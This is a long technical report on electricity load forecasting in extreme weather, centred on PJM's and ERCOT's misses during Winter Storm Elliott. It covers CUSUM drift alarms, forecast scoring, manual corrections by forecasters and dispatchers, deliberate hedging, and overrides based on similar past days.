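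The forecast for an unusual day can be too high or too low. Before Winter Storm Heather in January 2024, ERCOT forecast a peak of 85.5 GW, which would have broken its winter record by a wide margin. *Concerns over Winter Storm Heather in ERCOT Nullified* (Bennitt, 2025), a blog post for a company that sells rival forecasts, calls this a major miss, with load well below that figure. A large distance from past days is a reason for the operator to prepare for a bigger error, but not enough reason to raise the forecast.

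### Disagreement among models and weather vendors

PJM can compare the forecasts from its three weather vendors and from its load models. Its 2023 overview has a chart showing which models suit which conditions, such as holidays, extreme temperatures or drastic changes in the weather. If the models normally agree to within 2,000 MW and tomorrow's forecasts are 8,000 MW apart, at least one of them must be badly wrong.

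Agreement between models is much weaker evidence about a forecast than disagreement, because the spread between forecasts doesn't show errors that all the models share. Suppose five models forecast peaks of 125,000, 126,500, 127,000, 127,500 and 129,000 MW. The forecasts are within 4,000 MW of each other, but if load reaches 136,000 MW, all five are at least 7,000 MW too low.

Models share errors when engineers train them on the same few years, feed them the same weather forecast and leave out the same inputs. *A Perfect Storm of Uncertainty*, an account of Winter Storm Elliott by the forecasting software company Itron, notes that short-term models typically use three to five years of history, which may not include a Christmas that fell on a Sunday. When it did in 2022, some businesses closed on the Friday before, some on the Monday after, and some on both. Forecasters also did not know whether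 load would keep rising as it got colder, as it did, or level off once every heater was running continuously. Disagreement between two models that made opposite assumptions about this would have been a useful warning.

A neighbouring operator's forecast may not be an independent check, because both operators may use the same software. According to S&P Global, Itron's software forecasts about 65% of peak load across the nine North American grid operators. Weather vendors may also draw on the same national weather models, which predicted that the cold in Winter Storm Elliott would reach Texas later and be weaker than it was.

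Gas prices were a more independent sign. Sotkiewicz shows that at one trading point on the east coast, gas for 23 December cost $59.08 per million British thermal units, compared with $7.63 for the day before. Traders set that price on the morning of 22 December, before PJM fixed its day-ahead forecast, which suggests that they expected an exceptional day. But a forecaster could not have converted the prices into an estimate of demand in megawatts, because traders may have been more worried about gas supply and household heating than about electricity demand, and the Chicago price fell that morning.

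### ERCOT's holiday fault

Shortly before Winter Storm Elliott, ERCOT discovered that its load models were subtracting the holiday reduction twice. It traced the fault to an Itron software upgrade that went live on 6 December 2022. For example, if a holiday reduces a normal load of 70,000 MW by 5%, the forecast should be 66,500 MW. Subtracting the 5% twice gives 63,000 MW, about 5% too low.

ERCOT called its forecasts for 23 and 24 December "obviously too low". It doesn't describe a formal test that caught the fault, so staff probably noticed it by comparing the forecasts with the demand they expected in such cold. No major holiday fell between the upgrade and the storm, so the fault would not have shown up in earlier daily errors, and tracking them would have been little help.

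ERCOT switched to backup models from General Electric. Their forecasts were also too low, though ERCOT judged them better than those of its own faulty models. Calvin Opheim, an ERCOT forecaster, said in a presentation quoted by S&P Global that the backup could use only one weather provider, and that its errors were higher than the Itron models' would have been had they been working. General Electric replied that it was confident in its software and was helping ERCOT configure it properly.

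Itron disputed the diagnosis. Its forecasting director, Frank Monforte, told S&P Global, "This was not an issue with the software." As he understood it, ERCOT had not had time to test the new features thoroughly and so chose other forecasts. Both accounts could be largely true if the new version handled holidays in a way that clashed with ERCOT's existing settings, but neither company has published enough detail to confirm this. Both accounts imply that testing was incomplete. ERCOT has since decided to include holidays and other unusual conditions in its tests of software upgrades. Running the new version on data from the previous Christmas would probably have exposed the fault before 6 December.

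The episode also shows why a backup model needs its own checks. An operator that switches models just before a storm relies on a forecast it has monitored less closely, in conditions where both models are likely to perform poorly.

### Tracking errors during the day

Once the event begins, the operator can compare each hour's load with the forecast. A single large residual may be noise, whereas several moderate ones in the same direction suggest that the forecast is failing. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds them up:

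*S* = max(0, previous *S* + *z* − 0.5)

Here *z* is the residual divided by its standard deviation on ordinary days. It is positive when load is above the forecast. The test subtracts 0.5 each hour so that small errors do not accumulate, and resets *S* to zero whenever it would become negative. An alarm sounds when *S* exceeds 5. If the standard deviation is 2,000 MW, a forecast that falls steadily behind might produce these readings:

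| Hour | Residual (MW) | *z* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,400 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3,600 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 4,200 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 4,800 | 2.4 | 5.5 |

The alarm comes in the fifth hour. A rule that waited for one residual of three standard deviations would not have sounded at all.

The 0.5 comes from the general form of the test, which *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) sets out. The test divides how likely each error would be after a change by how likely it would be without one, then adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. For normally distributed errors and an upward shift of one standard deviation, the logarithm is exactly *z* − 0.5. *S* is therefore a running measure of the evidence that load has shifted upward by one standard deviation.

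Operators should measure errors against a fixed forecast, such as the official day-ahead one. PJM updates its hourly forecast with the latest load readings, so errors against the newest version can stay small all day while the day-ahead forecast, used to decide which plants would run, becomes increasingly inaccurate.

The formula above detects only under-forecasts. To detect over-forecasts, such as those in a typhoon, the operator runs a second sum with the sign of *z* reversed. A study of electricity prices, *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025), omits the alarm for low prices because they pose little risk. Omitting it for load forecasts would be a mistake, since operators also have to deal with surplus generation.

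### Whether the alarm leaves time to start a plant

An alarm that takes five hours comes too late to start much of the generating fleet. If load starts to outrun the forecast at noon, hourly readings trigger the alarm at about 5 p.m., close to the winter evening peak. On 23 December, PJM's operators considered starting about 3,000 MW of slow-starting plants during the evening peak but found that it was too late. They also did not call on customers who needed two hours' notice to reduce their use, because those cuts would have come after the peak. They could still call on customers who needed only 30 or 60 minutes' notice.

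Fast gas turbines can also start in time. PJM had expected to have about 16,000 MW of them available on the 23rd, beyond those it had already scheduled, but many generators failed when it called on them. A late-afternoon alarm is therefore useful only if the operator has kept fast plants in reserve and those plants have fuel.

A lower threshold would give earlier warning but more false alarms. With a threshold of 3, the alarm in the example would sound in the fourth hour. Readings every five minutes could also help, but because load changes slowly, the 12 readings in an hour contain much less independent information than 12 hourly readings.

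The alarm may be more useful for the next day's forecast. Between noon and 5:45 p.m. on 23 December, PJM raised its forecast for that evening by almost 5,000 MW. It raised its forecast for 8 a.m. the next morning by only 340 MW, to 120,177 MW, according to Sotkiewicz. The morning forecast reached 126,155 MW shortly before midnight, after PJM had made its day-ahead plan. The actual load was about 131,000 MW. If PJM had treated the evening's error as a warning about the morning, it would have had several more hours to find generation.

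### Low readings that mislead

PJM checked the errors in its forecast for 23 December when it prepared the forecast for the 24th, but it did so too early in the day. Load was below the forecast at that point, and the forecasting team concluded that the holiday was reducing demand and would continue to do so the next day. PJM lowered its forecast of the peak on the 24th from 124,000 MW, in a preliminary forecast made on 22 December, to 121,723 MW, when it should have raised it.

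A second CUSUM for over-forecasts might have supported the team's conclusion. The sum for under-forecasts would have stayed at zero through the morning and risen only after load exceeded the forecast. Resetting this sum to zero whenever it would go negative keeps low morning readings from delaying the alarm further, as they would in a simple running total.

Rerunning the model with the temperatures measured so far can help explain why morning load was below the forecast. If the rerun matches the actual load, the weather forecast was probably responsible. If the rerun is still too high, people may be using less power than usual, as PJM supposed. Neither result shows what load will be when it gets 20 degrees colder in the afternoon.

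Outages also reduce metered load below latent demand, which is what customers would use if none had lost power. Suppose the forecast is 10,000 MW and the meters show 9,300 MW, so the forecast appears to be 7.5% too high. If outages have removed 900 MW, latent demand is 10,200 MW and the forecast was 2% too low.

Customers who cut their use voluntarily have a similar effect. In Texas, customers with large flexible loads, such as cryptocurrency mines, cut their use by up to about 1,400 MW during Elliott in response to high prices, according to Woodfin. That was almost 2% of the record peak, enough to hide part of an under-forecast. Operators can add these cuts back to measured demand when they evaluate a model, but PJM notes that it has difficulty seeing in real time how much customers have cut.

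### Checking the forecast's stated range

Some forecasts come with a range as well as a single number. Load should fall inside an 80% range in about 80% of hours, which leaves roughly five hours a day outside it. Operators can count the hours when load is above the range and the hours when it is below. If load is above the range in 12 hours out of 24, either the forecast is too low or the range is too narrow.

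Errors in neighbouring hours tend to be similar, so one bad day does not prove that the forecast range is wrong. On 22 December 2022, ERCOT chose cautious forecasts of wind and solar output, which actual output should have exceeded about four times in five. Wind output exceeded its forecast, but cloud kept solar output below its own. One such shortfall is unremarkable, but ten in a row would mean that the forecasts were too high for output to exceed them four times in five.

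Ranges can also leave out whole sources of error. PJM's confidence interval, for example, is based on varying the forecast temperature by a couple of degrees, so it covers small temperature errors but not errors in the load model itself. In cold weather, 2°F corresponds to about 1,800 MW, based on the chart of load against temperature in PJM's 2023 overview. PJM's average error at the daily peak in January 2026 was about 2,400 MW, so load would probably fall outside a range that narrow on around half of winter days. On 23 December 2022, the error was about five times that 1,800 MW.

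Hu and colleagues warn that a model's stated uncertainty can become unreliable when conditions differ from its training data. A forecast range that passed every check on ordinary days may therefore be far too narrow in a storm, and the peak may be over before enough hours have fallen outside the range to show this.

### False alarms and evidence on drift detection

With independent, normally distributed errors, a CUSUM with these settings gives a false alarm about once every 39 days. Real load errors persist from hour to hour, so false alarms would be more frequent. *Coupling Precipitation Forecasting and Early Warning with Reverse-Martingale Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) addresses this problem in a rainfall warning system by repeatedly resampling stretches of uneventful history and setting the threshold so that false alarms come at a chosen average interval. A grid operator could do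 the same with ordinary days, keeping each day's hours in order.

Large deviations can also keep a CUSUM in alarm after the shift has ended (*Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations*, 2021). If a storm pushes *S* to 20 and the forecast then becomes perfect, *S* falls by only 0.5 an hour and takes 30 hours to return to 5. Operators can avoid this delay by resetting the sum once they have dealt with the cause.

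Statisticians call gradual or sudden changes of this kind drift, and have developed many automatic detectors for it. No grid operator appears to have published a trial of a drift detector on the load forecast it uses in daily operation, so the recent evidence comes from related problems. *AdaptLSTM* (2026), which forecasts demand for cloud computing, says that the use of drift detectors on numerical time series has been little studied, because most detectors monitor models that sort items into categories.

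More sensitive detectors may not help much. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) found that the residuals in one series of about 70,000 observations were never stable for long, so a more precise method would only have detected more changes throughout the series. The analysis instead ranked the changes by size and kept the ten largest. Operators similarly need to know which shifts are large enough to justify starting a plant.

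*When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (2026) tested whether alarms are worth acting on. It used a simple running measure of forecast error to decide when to choose a new model for each series. This matched the results of constant updating, but a fixed schedule with the same number of updates did equally well. The study did not cover electricity load, and good timing may matter more in a storm than during slow changes. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that an alarm adds value just because forecasts improve after someone installs it.

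Acting on a false alarm also makes forecasts less accurate. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) explains that correcting a forecast by its latest errors removes much of the bias after a real shift but adds random error when nothing has changed. If load runs 3% high for two hours because of a passing cloud bank, raising the evening forecast by 3% makes it worse.

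### Backcasts after the event

Each month, ERCOT publishes on its *Load Forecast* page the average errors of its forecasts made three hours, six hours and a day ahead, along with the average error of its backcasts, which are reruns with the actual weather. The page also charts how often the forecasts were too high or too low. If the day-ahead error rises while the backcast error stays flat, the weather forecast is the likely cause. If both rise, the load model needs checking.

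ERCOT produces these backcasts with its current models. If engineers have since retrained a model on data that include the storm, it may reproduce demand during the storm well, and the original failure may look like an error in the weather forecast. To investigate a miss, engineers need to keep a copy of the model as it was on the day of the forecast.

PJM reviews its forecast errors daily and explains them in writing every month. Smith and Kimmel's brief explanations of the January 2026 errors are useful, but saying that temperatures were much warmer than forecast does not show how much error would have remained if the model had been rerun with the actual weather.

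### Scoring extreme days

Alison Silverstein, a consultant who has worked for the Texas and federal energy regulators, told S&P Global that the usual measure of forecast accuracy, the mean absolute percentage error, was "wholly inappropriate" because the size of the misses is what matters. In January 2026, for example, PJM's average error at the peak was 1.87%, but its largest was 7.65%, apparently on 27 January.

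Extreme days are too rare to score reliably on their own. Suppose an operator compares two models on storm days, and the difference between their errors varies from storm to storm with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. After four storms, the average difference has a standard error of 3/√4 = 1.5 points, so the operator couldn't distinguish a real advantage of 1 point from chance. Detecting it with reasonable confidence would take about 36 storms. At two storms a year, that would take 18 years, and customers, heating systems and the models themselves would have changed by then.

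The choice of days can also bias the score. If analysts include only days when load turned out to be exceptionally high, a model that adds 5% to every forecast will look good. They should choose days using something known in advance, such as the weather forecast, so that false alarms count too.

Hu and colleagues identify extreme days from the load itself. They compare each day's load curve with those of the seven days before and after it, using a distance measure that allows for peaks arriving earlier or later, and label the day extreme if its average distance from those curves is more than three standard deviations above normal. This is a convenient way to build a test set from eight years of PJM data, but operators could not use it on the day because it requires the following week's readings. It could also miss days in a long cold spell, because they resemble the days around them, and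 it could label an ordinary holiday extreme.

Silverstein also complained that the industry has no standards for forecast accuracy in extreme weather. A common definition of an extreme day would let operators pool their results and reach a useful sample sooner. But pooling would help less than the number of operators suggests. PJM, MISO, SPP and TVA all under-forecast load during Winter Storm Elliott, but they faced the same storm with models that had similar gaps, so their results are closer to one independent observation than to four.

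## Correction by forecasters and dispatchers

When a model's forecast looks wrong, forecasters or dispatchers (the control-room staff who tell power plants when to run) may use their judgement to change it. This is called an expert correction. PJM's staff made two during Winter Storm Elliott. They raised the peak forecast for 23 December 2022, which reduced that day's error, and lowered the one for 24 December, which increased that day's error by about the same amount.

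### What people know that the model does not

People can easily find out many of the inputs that load models lack. A forecaster can read that a city has told its offices to close at 2 p.m., or learn from a steelworks that it will shut down before a typhoon. Dispatchers know which lines are out of service and which customers have agreed to cut their use. Converting these facts into megawatts still takes judgement. If a district's factories normally draw 600 MW and half of them plan to close, a reasonable first guess is a 300 MW reduction, but the actual reduction may be smaller if the largest factories stay open.

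Forecasters also know how each model has performed in the past. If one model usually overestimates demand after a cold front passes, they can give it less weight the next day.

The OTexts textbook chapter *Judgmental adjustments* advises forecasters to change a forecast when they have significant extra information or strong evidence that a change is needed. It warns against correcting for a pattern they think the model missed, because people tend to see patterns in random noise. By this standard, a closure notice is a better reason to change a load forecast than a sense that load has been running low lately, which is a poor reason.

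### How PJM adjusts a forecast

According to its Elliott report, PJM's support staff review the weather and recent forecast errors each day. They compare these with each model's known strengths and biases, then recommend a change to the dispatchers. The two groups agree on the final day-ahead forecast, and dispatchers can keep adjusting it throughout their shift with help from the forecasting team.

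At least two days before a holiday, the team looks up the models' errors and the weather on the same holiday in earlier years, then calculates an adjustment to offset any repeated bias. As a hypothetical example, suppose the models forecast a holiday peak of 120,000 MW, and their forecasts for that holiday were 2%, 3% and 4% too high in the past three years. The average error is 3%, so the corrected forecast is 120,000 / 1.03, or about 116,500 MW.

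This is closer to a statistical correction than to a hunch, but it is based on only three days. If all three were mild, the correction may be wrong for a holiday in severe cold.

PJM had strengthened this routine in the years before Elliott to correct its winter holiday forecasts, which had more often been too high than too low. During Elliott, however, the forecast was too low.

### The two corrections in Winter Storm Elliott

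On 19 December, PJM's forecasters emailed dispatchers a warning of blizzard conditions and extreme cold, and met with extra staff to discuss the holiday forecasts. From 21 to 23 December, the forecasters worked on site with the dispatchers every day.

On the 22nd, the two groups raised the next day's peak forecast from 124,600 to 127,000 MW. According to Sotkiewicz, PJM's forecast for 6 p.m. on the 23rd rose from 123,499 MW at 5:45 a.m. on the 22nd to 125,821 MW at 11:45 a.m., and was the same at 11:45 p.m.

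The team made the second change on the 23rd, when low early readings led them to expect a holiday effect on the 24th as well. The final forecast for the 24th was lower than the preliminary one.

| Day | Forecast before the change (MW) | Forecast after (MW) | Actual peak (MW) | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December | 124,600 | 127,000 | 136,010 | −8.4% | −6.6% |
| 24 December | 124,000 | 121,723 | 131,113 | −5.4% | −7.2% |

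The 2,400 MW increase removed about a fifth of the error for the 23rd. Removing all of it would have taken an increase of 11,410 MW, or 9%, which is a lot to add by judgement. The 2,277 MW reduction increased the error for the 24th by about a third. Over the two days, the average size of the error was 6.9% both with and without the changes.

It is hard to say how much of the 2,277 MW cut came from the holiday judgement, because newer weather forecasts may also have contributed. Sotkiewicz's figures show no reduction during the 23rd in the forecast for 8 a.m. on the 24th. At 5:45 a.m. on the 23rd that forecast was 119,745 MW, 8.6% too low, and twelve hours later it was 432 MW higher. Staff may have made the cut before dawn, or only in the forecasts for other hours. Most of the harm from the holiday judgement may have come from making staff reluctant to raise the forecast as the evening load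 climbed.

PJM's account does not name the models that staff overrode or give each model's forecast, so outsiders cannot tell whether one of them was more accurate. It is also unclear whether 124,600 and 124,000 MW were the models' own figures. The models already account for holidays, and the team had been working on holiday corrections since the 19th. If the starting figures included a manual holiday reduction, lowering the forecast for the 24th again may have counted the same effect more than once, much as ERCOT's software did that week.

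Corrections during the night shift were much more accurate. By 5:45 a.m., the forecast for 8 a.m. on the 24th had reached 129,244 MW, only 1.4% below the actual load. But by then PJM could add only plants that could start within about two hours.

PJM changed its forecasting process after Winter Storm Elliott. By December 2023, according to its progress report *Winter Storm Elliott Recommendations* (2024), it had improved forecast staffing and written internal procedures for identifying and adjusting for the risk of large errors in extreme weather. It had also begun running its long-term planning model, which uses a longer history and a different method, alongside its operational models. The report gives no figures on whether accuracy improved. PJM's best-known winter misses since then, including the one in Winter Storm Fern, have been over-forecasts. Staff who remember a serious under-forecast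 may err on the high side in the next storm, although the weather forecast explains most of the error in Fern.

### How much weight to give a recent error

According to Goodwin and Fildes, who study forecasting in companies, a large error in one forecast is one of the things that prompt people to adjust the next. This is sensible when the cause of the error persists. A factory that has closed for the month will cause the same over-forecast today as it did yesterday, but an error caused by a bank of cloud probably won't recur.

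The right response depends on how much of the error is likely to last. Suppose errors have a lasting part with a standard deviation of *p* and a one-off part with a standard deviation of *q*, and the two are unrelated. The best share of the latest error to carry forward is then

*p*² / (*p*² + *q*²)

If *p* is 1,000 MW and *q* is 2,000 MW, the share is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. A load 3,000 MW below the forecast would then justify lowering tomorrow's forecast by 600 MW. Lowering it by the full 3,000 MW would, on average, make it worse.

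The share should be even smaller when tomorrow will be unlike today. On 23 December, PJM's team forecast the coldest day of the weekend using readings taken before load surged that evening. Even if the holiday had lowered demand that morning, it could easily have had less effect the next day, when it was colder.

People can also change a forecast too little because they stay close to the number they started from, which psychologists call anchoring. The increase on 22 December is consistent with anchoring, since it was in the right direction but covered only a fifth of the gap. But a careful team with weak evidence would also have made a small change, so one case cannot show that anchoring was the cause.

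A second forecaster can reduce anchoring by making an estimate before seeing the model's. A forecaster who started from the load on 30 January 2014, the cold day that Sotkiewicz recommends as a comparison, would have proposed about 136,400 MW. Averaging that with the 124,600 MW forecast gives 130,500 MW, which would have been 4% too low. Sotkiewicz chose the day with hindsight, so this example does not prove that the method works.

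### Evidence on whether corrections help

Few studies measure the corrections that electricity forecasters make. The closest comes from Électricité de France (EDF), France's main power company. *On particle filters applied to electricity load forecasting* (Launay, Philippe and Lamarche, 2012) compared the mean absolute percentage errors of a fairly simple statistical model with those of the forecast EDF used in its operations from 2009. EDF's forecast was the average of two statistical forecasts, each of which staff had adjusted by hand.

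| Days scored | Statistical model alone | EDF's adjusted forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 1.43% | 1.23% |
| All except bank holidays | 1.17% | 1.22% |

EDF's advantage came entirely from the holidays. Launay and colleagues count about a quarter of all days as bank holidays, presumably because they include the days around each holiday. If the same share applies to the days they scored, the errors on holidays were roughly 2.3% for the model and 1.3% for EDF.

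The manual changes explain only part of that gap, and perhaps not much of it. EDF's forecast also used a more detailed calendar and took in new load readings about every four hours, while the model forecast a full day ahead. EDF's one disadvantage was that it had to use forecast temperatures, while the model received the actual ones. The results are consistent with manual changes helping most on unusual days and little on ordinary ones, but they don't isolate the effect of those changes.

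Much larger studies exist for companies that forecast sales. *Forecast value added in demand planning* combines about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Forecasters' adjustments to the algorithm's forecasts improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Downward adjustments, particularly large ones, usually helped, while upward adjustments were more likely to do harm. There was only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. They seemed to respond instead to cues that were irrelevant or less informative.

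KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* describes a study of 30 million forecasts at a large European grocery retailer, where planners, on average, did not improve on the AI system's accuracy. They tended to overcompensate for weather and discounts that the system had already taken into account. A load forecaster would make the same mistake by adding 3,000 MW because tomorrow will be cold, when the model already accounts for the temperature. The addition makes sense only if there is reason to think the model understates the effect of that cold, for example because its training data include no temperatures that low.

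The finding about direction probably doesn't apply to electricity. Sales planners often raise forecasts because they hope to sell more, so their upward changes are suspect. Grid operators have no sales target, and in Elliott the upward change helped while the downward one did harm. But the tendency behind the finding, to adjust forecasts toward an outcome people want or fear, may still apply to grid operators, who fear a shortage.

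Large cuts may work better because people probably make them only when they have definite news, such as the loss of a major customer. Small changes more often reflect a vague impression, and they can't help much anyway. If a model's typical error is 2,000 MW, moving its forecast by 200 MW will rarely matter.

### Corrections for disconnected customers

After a hurricane, an operator may know exactly which substations have lost power. Triebe, Passow and colleagues (2025) worked with MISO on a model that forecasts load separately at each substation or similar point on the network. In *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes*, they propose that the operator correct for outages by multiplying each affected point's forecast by a factor between zero and one, then adding up the forecasts for all points to get the regional forecast.

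For example, suppose a region's forecast is 1,000 MW and the storm has hit three substations:

| Substation | Forecast (MW) | Share still connected | Corrected forecast (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 25 | 0.4 | 10 |
| C | 15 | 0.8 | 12 |

The correction removes 58 MW, so the new regional forecast is 942 MW. Once meter readings follow a steady pattern, the operator can switch to correcting the forecast for each point by its recent errors.

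Operators use a substation's past share of the regional load to estimate how much load it has lost. Triebe and colleagues tested this approach on a utility with more than 100 substations. Splitting the regional forecast by past shares gave an average error of 7.79 MW per substation, compared with 0.38 MW when the model forecast each substation directly. Average loads at these substations ranged from 0.16 to 37 MW, so an error of nearly 8 MW would make the correction meaningless for many of them.

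Their model also helps with closures because it adds separate effects for time of day, day of the week, recent load, temperature and holidays. If offices close, staff can change the weekday effect without changing the temperature effect. They can also raise the forecast for residential districts and lower it for commercial ones, since people who stay home use more power there.

Triebe and colleagues acknowledge that because the model simply adds the effects of its inputs, the effect of one input cannot depend on another. A holiday therefore removes the same load in mild weather as in severe cold. PJM's staff misjudged the combination of a holiday and severe cold. Triebe and colleagues measured the accuracy of the model's forecasts and illustrated the corrections with examples, but they did not test whether operators who use the system make better corrections in a storm.

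### Forecasting high on purpose

Operators sometimes raise a forecast because a shortage would be much worse than a surplus. Itron's *Developing a combined operational load forecast* notes that a wide range of model forecasts can lead operators to hedge against the worst case.

A standard result in inventory theory gives the size of the hedge. If each megawatt of shortage costs *u* and each megawatt of surplus costs *o*, the cheapest level to plan for is the one that load has a *u* / (*u* + *o*) probability of staying below. For example, if a shortage costs $900 per megawatt in an hour and a surplus costs $100, that probability is 90%. If forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2,000 MW, the cheapest level is then 2,560 MW above the central forecast.

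| | Central forecast | Forecast plus 2,560 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall (MW) | 800 | 95 |
| Average surplus (MW) | 800 | 2,660 |
| Average cost per hour | $800,000 | $350,000 |

The average surplus more than triples, but the total cost falls by more than half. The best addition depends heavily on the cost of a shortage, which is hard to estimate. If a shortage costs $300 per megawatt, the best addition is only about 1,350 MW.

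The cost of such caution is hard to find in public accounts because PJM's uplift payments also cover costs unrelated to the load forecast. Concern about these payments can also make an operator less cautious. Sotkiewicz says PJM seemed fixated on avoiding uplift before Elliott and ordered no extra capacity on 22 December for the following day. But PJM reports that its reliability runs added 3,168 MW for the 23rd. The two may be counting different kinds of orders.

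Operators can prepare for extra load by keeping the central forecast and holding more reserves, which keeps the size of the safety margin visible. If forecasters instead add 2,500 MW to the forecast for safety and dispatchers then add reserves for forecast error, they cover the same risk twice. A margin hidden in the forecast also makes past errors harder to interpret, because an analyst who later sees a 2% over-forecast can't tell whether it was deliberate or a mistake. In a typhoon, load models already tend to forecast too high, so adding a margin increases the surplus.

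As a hedge for 24 December, PJM had scheduled about 6,000 MW of generation beyond what the day-ahead market had selected. It expected about 155,700 MW to be available, roughly 34,000 MW more than its forecast peak. That margin would have covered the forecast error of 9,390 MW several times over if the plants had run. After the storm, PJM adjusted the conditions that trigger additional operating reserves, and by December 2023 it was considering raising its day-ahead reserves according to the risk of a load forecast error.

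### Keeping and scoring a record of changes

An operator has to keep the unadjusted forecast to learn whether corrections help. PJM's public Data Viewer stores a day-ahead forecast under the label "Original", but staff adjust that forecast before PJM posts it. A useful record would contain the unadjusted model forecast, the weather forecast it used, each adjusted value, and the time, author and reason for each change.

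The simplest way to score a manual change to a forecast is to subtract the absolute error after the change from the absolute error before it. For PJM's peaks during Winter Storm Elliott, this gives a gain of 1.8 percentage points on 23 December and a loss of 1.7 on the 24th. Storms alone would supply too few cases to compare types of correction, but scoring changes over a few hundred ordinary days and grouping them by reason might show that corrections for known closures help and corrections for recent errors don't.

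Forecasting software can collect much of this automatically. *Large Language Model-Empowered Interactive Load Forecasting* (2025) describes a tool that lets users overwrite single values, scale the forecast over a stretch of hours, or have the tool scale it whenever load or temperature passes a threshold. The paper proposes that the system log these changes over time, including how far users raise forecasts in heat waves and what errors follow.

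*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) has a language model adjust the forecast itself. It limits the model to a set of permitted actions and requires evidence for each, to guard against the bias, overreaction and undocumented changes that research has found in manual adjustment. An operator could apply the same rules to its staff, but recording the evidence on a form that takes ten minutes to fill in would be a burden during an emergency.

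A good record of past adjustments can also improve later corrections. *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts* found that a considerable part of the error in adjusted forecasts was systematic and therefore predictable. Its correction methods, some of which relate the final error to the size of the adjustment, made forecasts substantially more accurate. For example, if past increases of 1,000 MW left the forecast 400 MW too high on average, the operator should apply only 600 MW of the next such increase. The larger study of sales forecasts also found that removing bias this way worked.

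Published electricity forecasts contain predictable errors too. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* cites work that uses past errors to correct European grid operators' day-ahead load forecasts. It also notes that the first published load figures are provisional and that the settled ones can arrive up to three months later. If staff raise a forecast by 500 MW and the load figure is later revised by 800 MW, a correction that first looked helpful may turn out to have made the forecast less accurate. Operators should therefore score corrections again once the load data are final.

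Dispatchers who have never worked through a severe storm can practise on past ones. PJM lists dispatcher training among its ways of reducing forecast error. In a realistic exercise, trainees would receive the model forecasts and weather reports available the day before, correct the forecast, and only then see the actual load. The exercises should include storms in which the forecast was too high, such as Fern, or trainees will learn always to raise the forecast.

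### Reliability standards, AI law and audits

The reliability standards that PJM cites in its Elliott report cover emergency preparation, the data companies must supply, and how quickly an operator must restore balance. One of them, BAL-002, gives an operator 15 minutes to recover after the sudden loss of a large generator. PJM took 15 minutes and 52 seconds on the evening of 23 December. Another North American standard, TOP-002, requires a next-day plan that covers expected demand, and a revision after recent winter storms added a method for five-day hourly forecasts in extreme cold. These rules make the operator responsible for its plan but let it decide how staff should check or correct a model's load forecast.

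The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring a human check. It classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity. Such systems must keep automatic logs and allow a person to oversee and override them. These requirements phase in over several years. Whether a day-ahead load forecast counts as a safety component is debatable, because people can correct its errors and reserves can cover them before customers are affected. An AI system that scheduled plants directly from its own forecast would be more likely to qualify.

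Regulators have warned that the increasing use of AI to manage utilities creates new risks for critical infrastructure (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). A month later, an expert said that most utilities would not be able to reconstruct an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons (Wilden, 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*). Wilden's article covers several uses of AI, including demand forecasting.

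A utility can reproduce an ordinary load model's forecast by saving the model version, the weather forecast and the load readings, then rerunning the model. If the model is a neural network, the reason for the forecast may still be unclear. Corrections proposed by an AI agent that reads news reports and closure notices are harder to reproduce. The utility would have to save the text the agent read, because a city's closure notice may have changed or disappeared by the next morning.

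## Replacing the model's forecast with rules, similar days and scenarios

An operator that expects its load model to fail can replace the forecast with a past day, a rule or a scenario that staff have agreed on in advance. Staff then work out the size of the change before the storm instead of judging it case by case in the control room. However, they have few past storms to work from.

### Choosing and scaling a similar day

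The simplest override is to copy the load curve of a past storm day. For a typhoon, forecasters should choose that day by the official warning level and the hours it was in force, whether it was a working day, how close the storm's track came to the city, and the season. These factors determine who is at work and who has power.

Normal load changes from year to year, so the forecaster has to scale the old curve hour by hour:

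forecast = normal load now × (load on the past storm day / normal load then)

In an invented example, load at 3 p.m. on the past storm day was 6,660 MW, a ratio of 0.74 to the normal 9,000 MW for that hour. If normal load is now 10,000 MW, the forecast is 7,400 MW. Copying the old curve without scaling would give 6,660 MW, which is 10% too low if the ratio still holds.

When a forecaster multiplies a forecast by the percentage of normal load seen in a past storm, "normal" has to mean the same thing in the percentage and the forecast. In the earlier typhoon example, cooler air, closures and outages reduced load from 10,000 to 7,429 MW. That is 74.3% of the load on a normal summer afternoon, but 80.8% of the 9,200 MW that a model given the correct temperature would have forecast. A forecaster who multiplied the 9,200 MW by 74.3% would count the cooler air twice and get about 6,835 MW, which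 is 8% too low.

Forecasters also need to treat outages separately, because outages vary more between storms than closures do. They can add the load lost to outages back to the past day's curve, scale the result, and then subtract the load expected to be lost in the coming storm.

In severe cold, the way temperature changes through the day can matter as much as its lowest point. During Winter Storm Elliott, temperatures fell for most of 23 December 2022, and PJM's load climbed from before dawn until evening. A search by daily high and low would probably have found days that were coldest at dawn, and on such days load usually peaks in the morning. *24-Hour Load Forecasting For Anomalous Weather Days Using Hourly Temperature* (강, 박 and 송, 2016) instead searches for past days with similar hourly temperatures, including long continuous falls or rises. The hourly values can be interpolated from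 temperature forecasts at three-hour intervals, which Korean forecasters had only recently begun to receive. The paper reports high accuracy in a case study.

### When no past day fits

Each extra condition shrinks the list of candidate days. Suppose a city's workplaces close for two typhoons a year, and the operator has eight years of records. That gives 16 storm days, of which about 11 fall on weekdays. If half of those were direct hits, and half of the direct hits came in the same part of the season, about three days remain.

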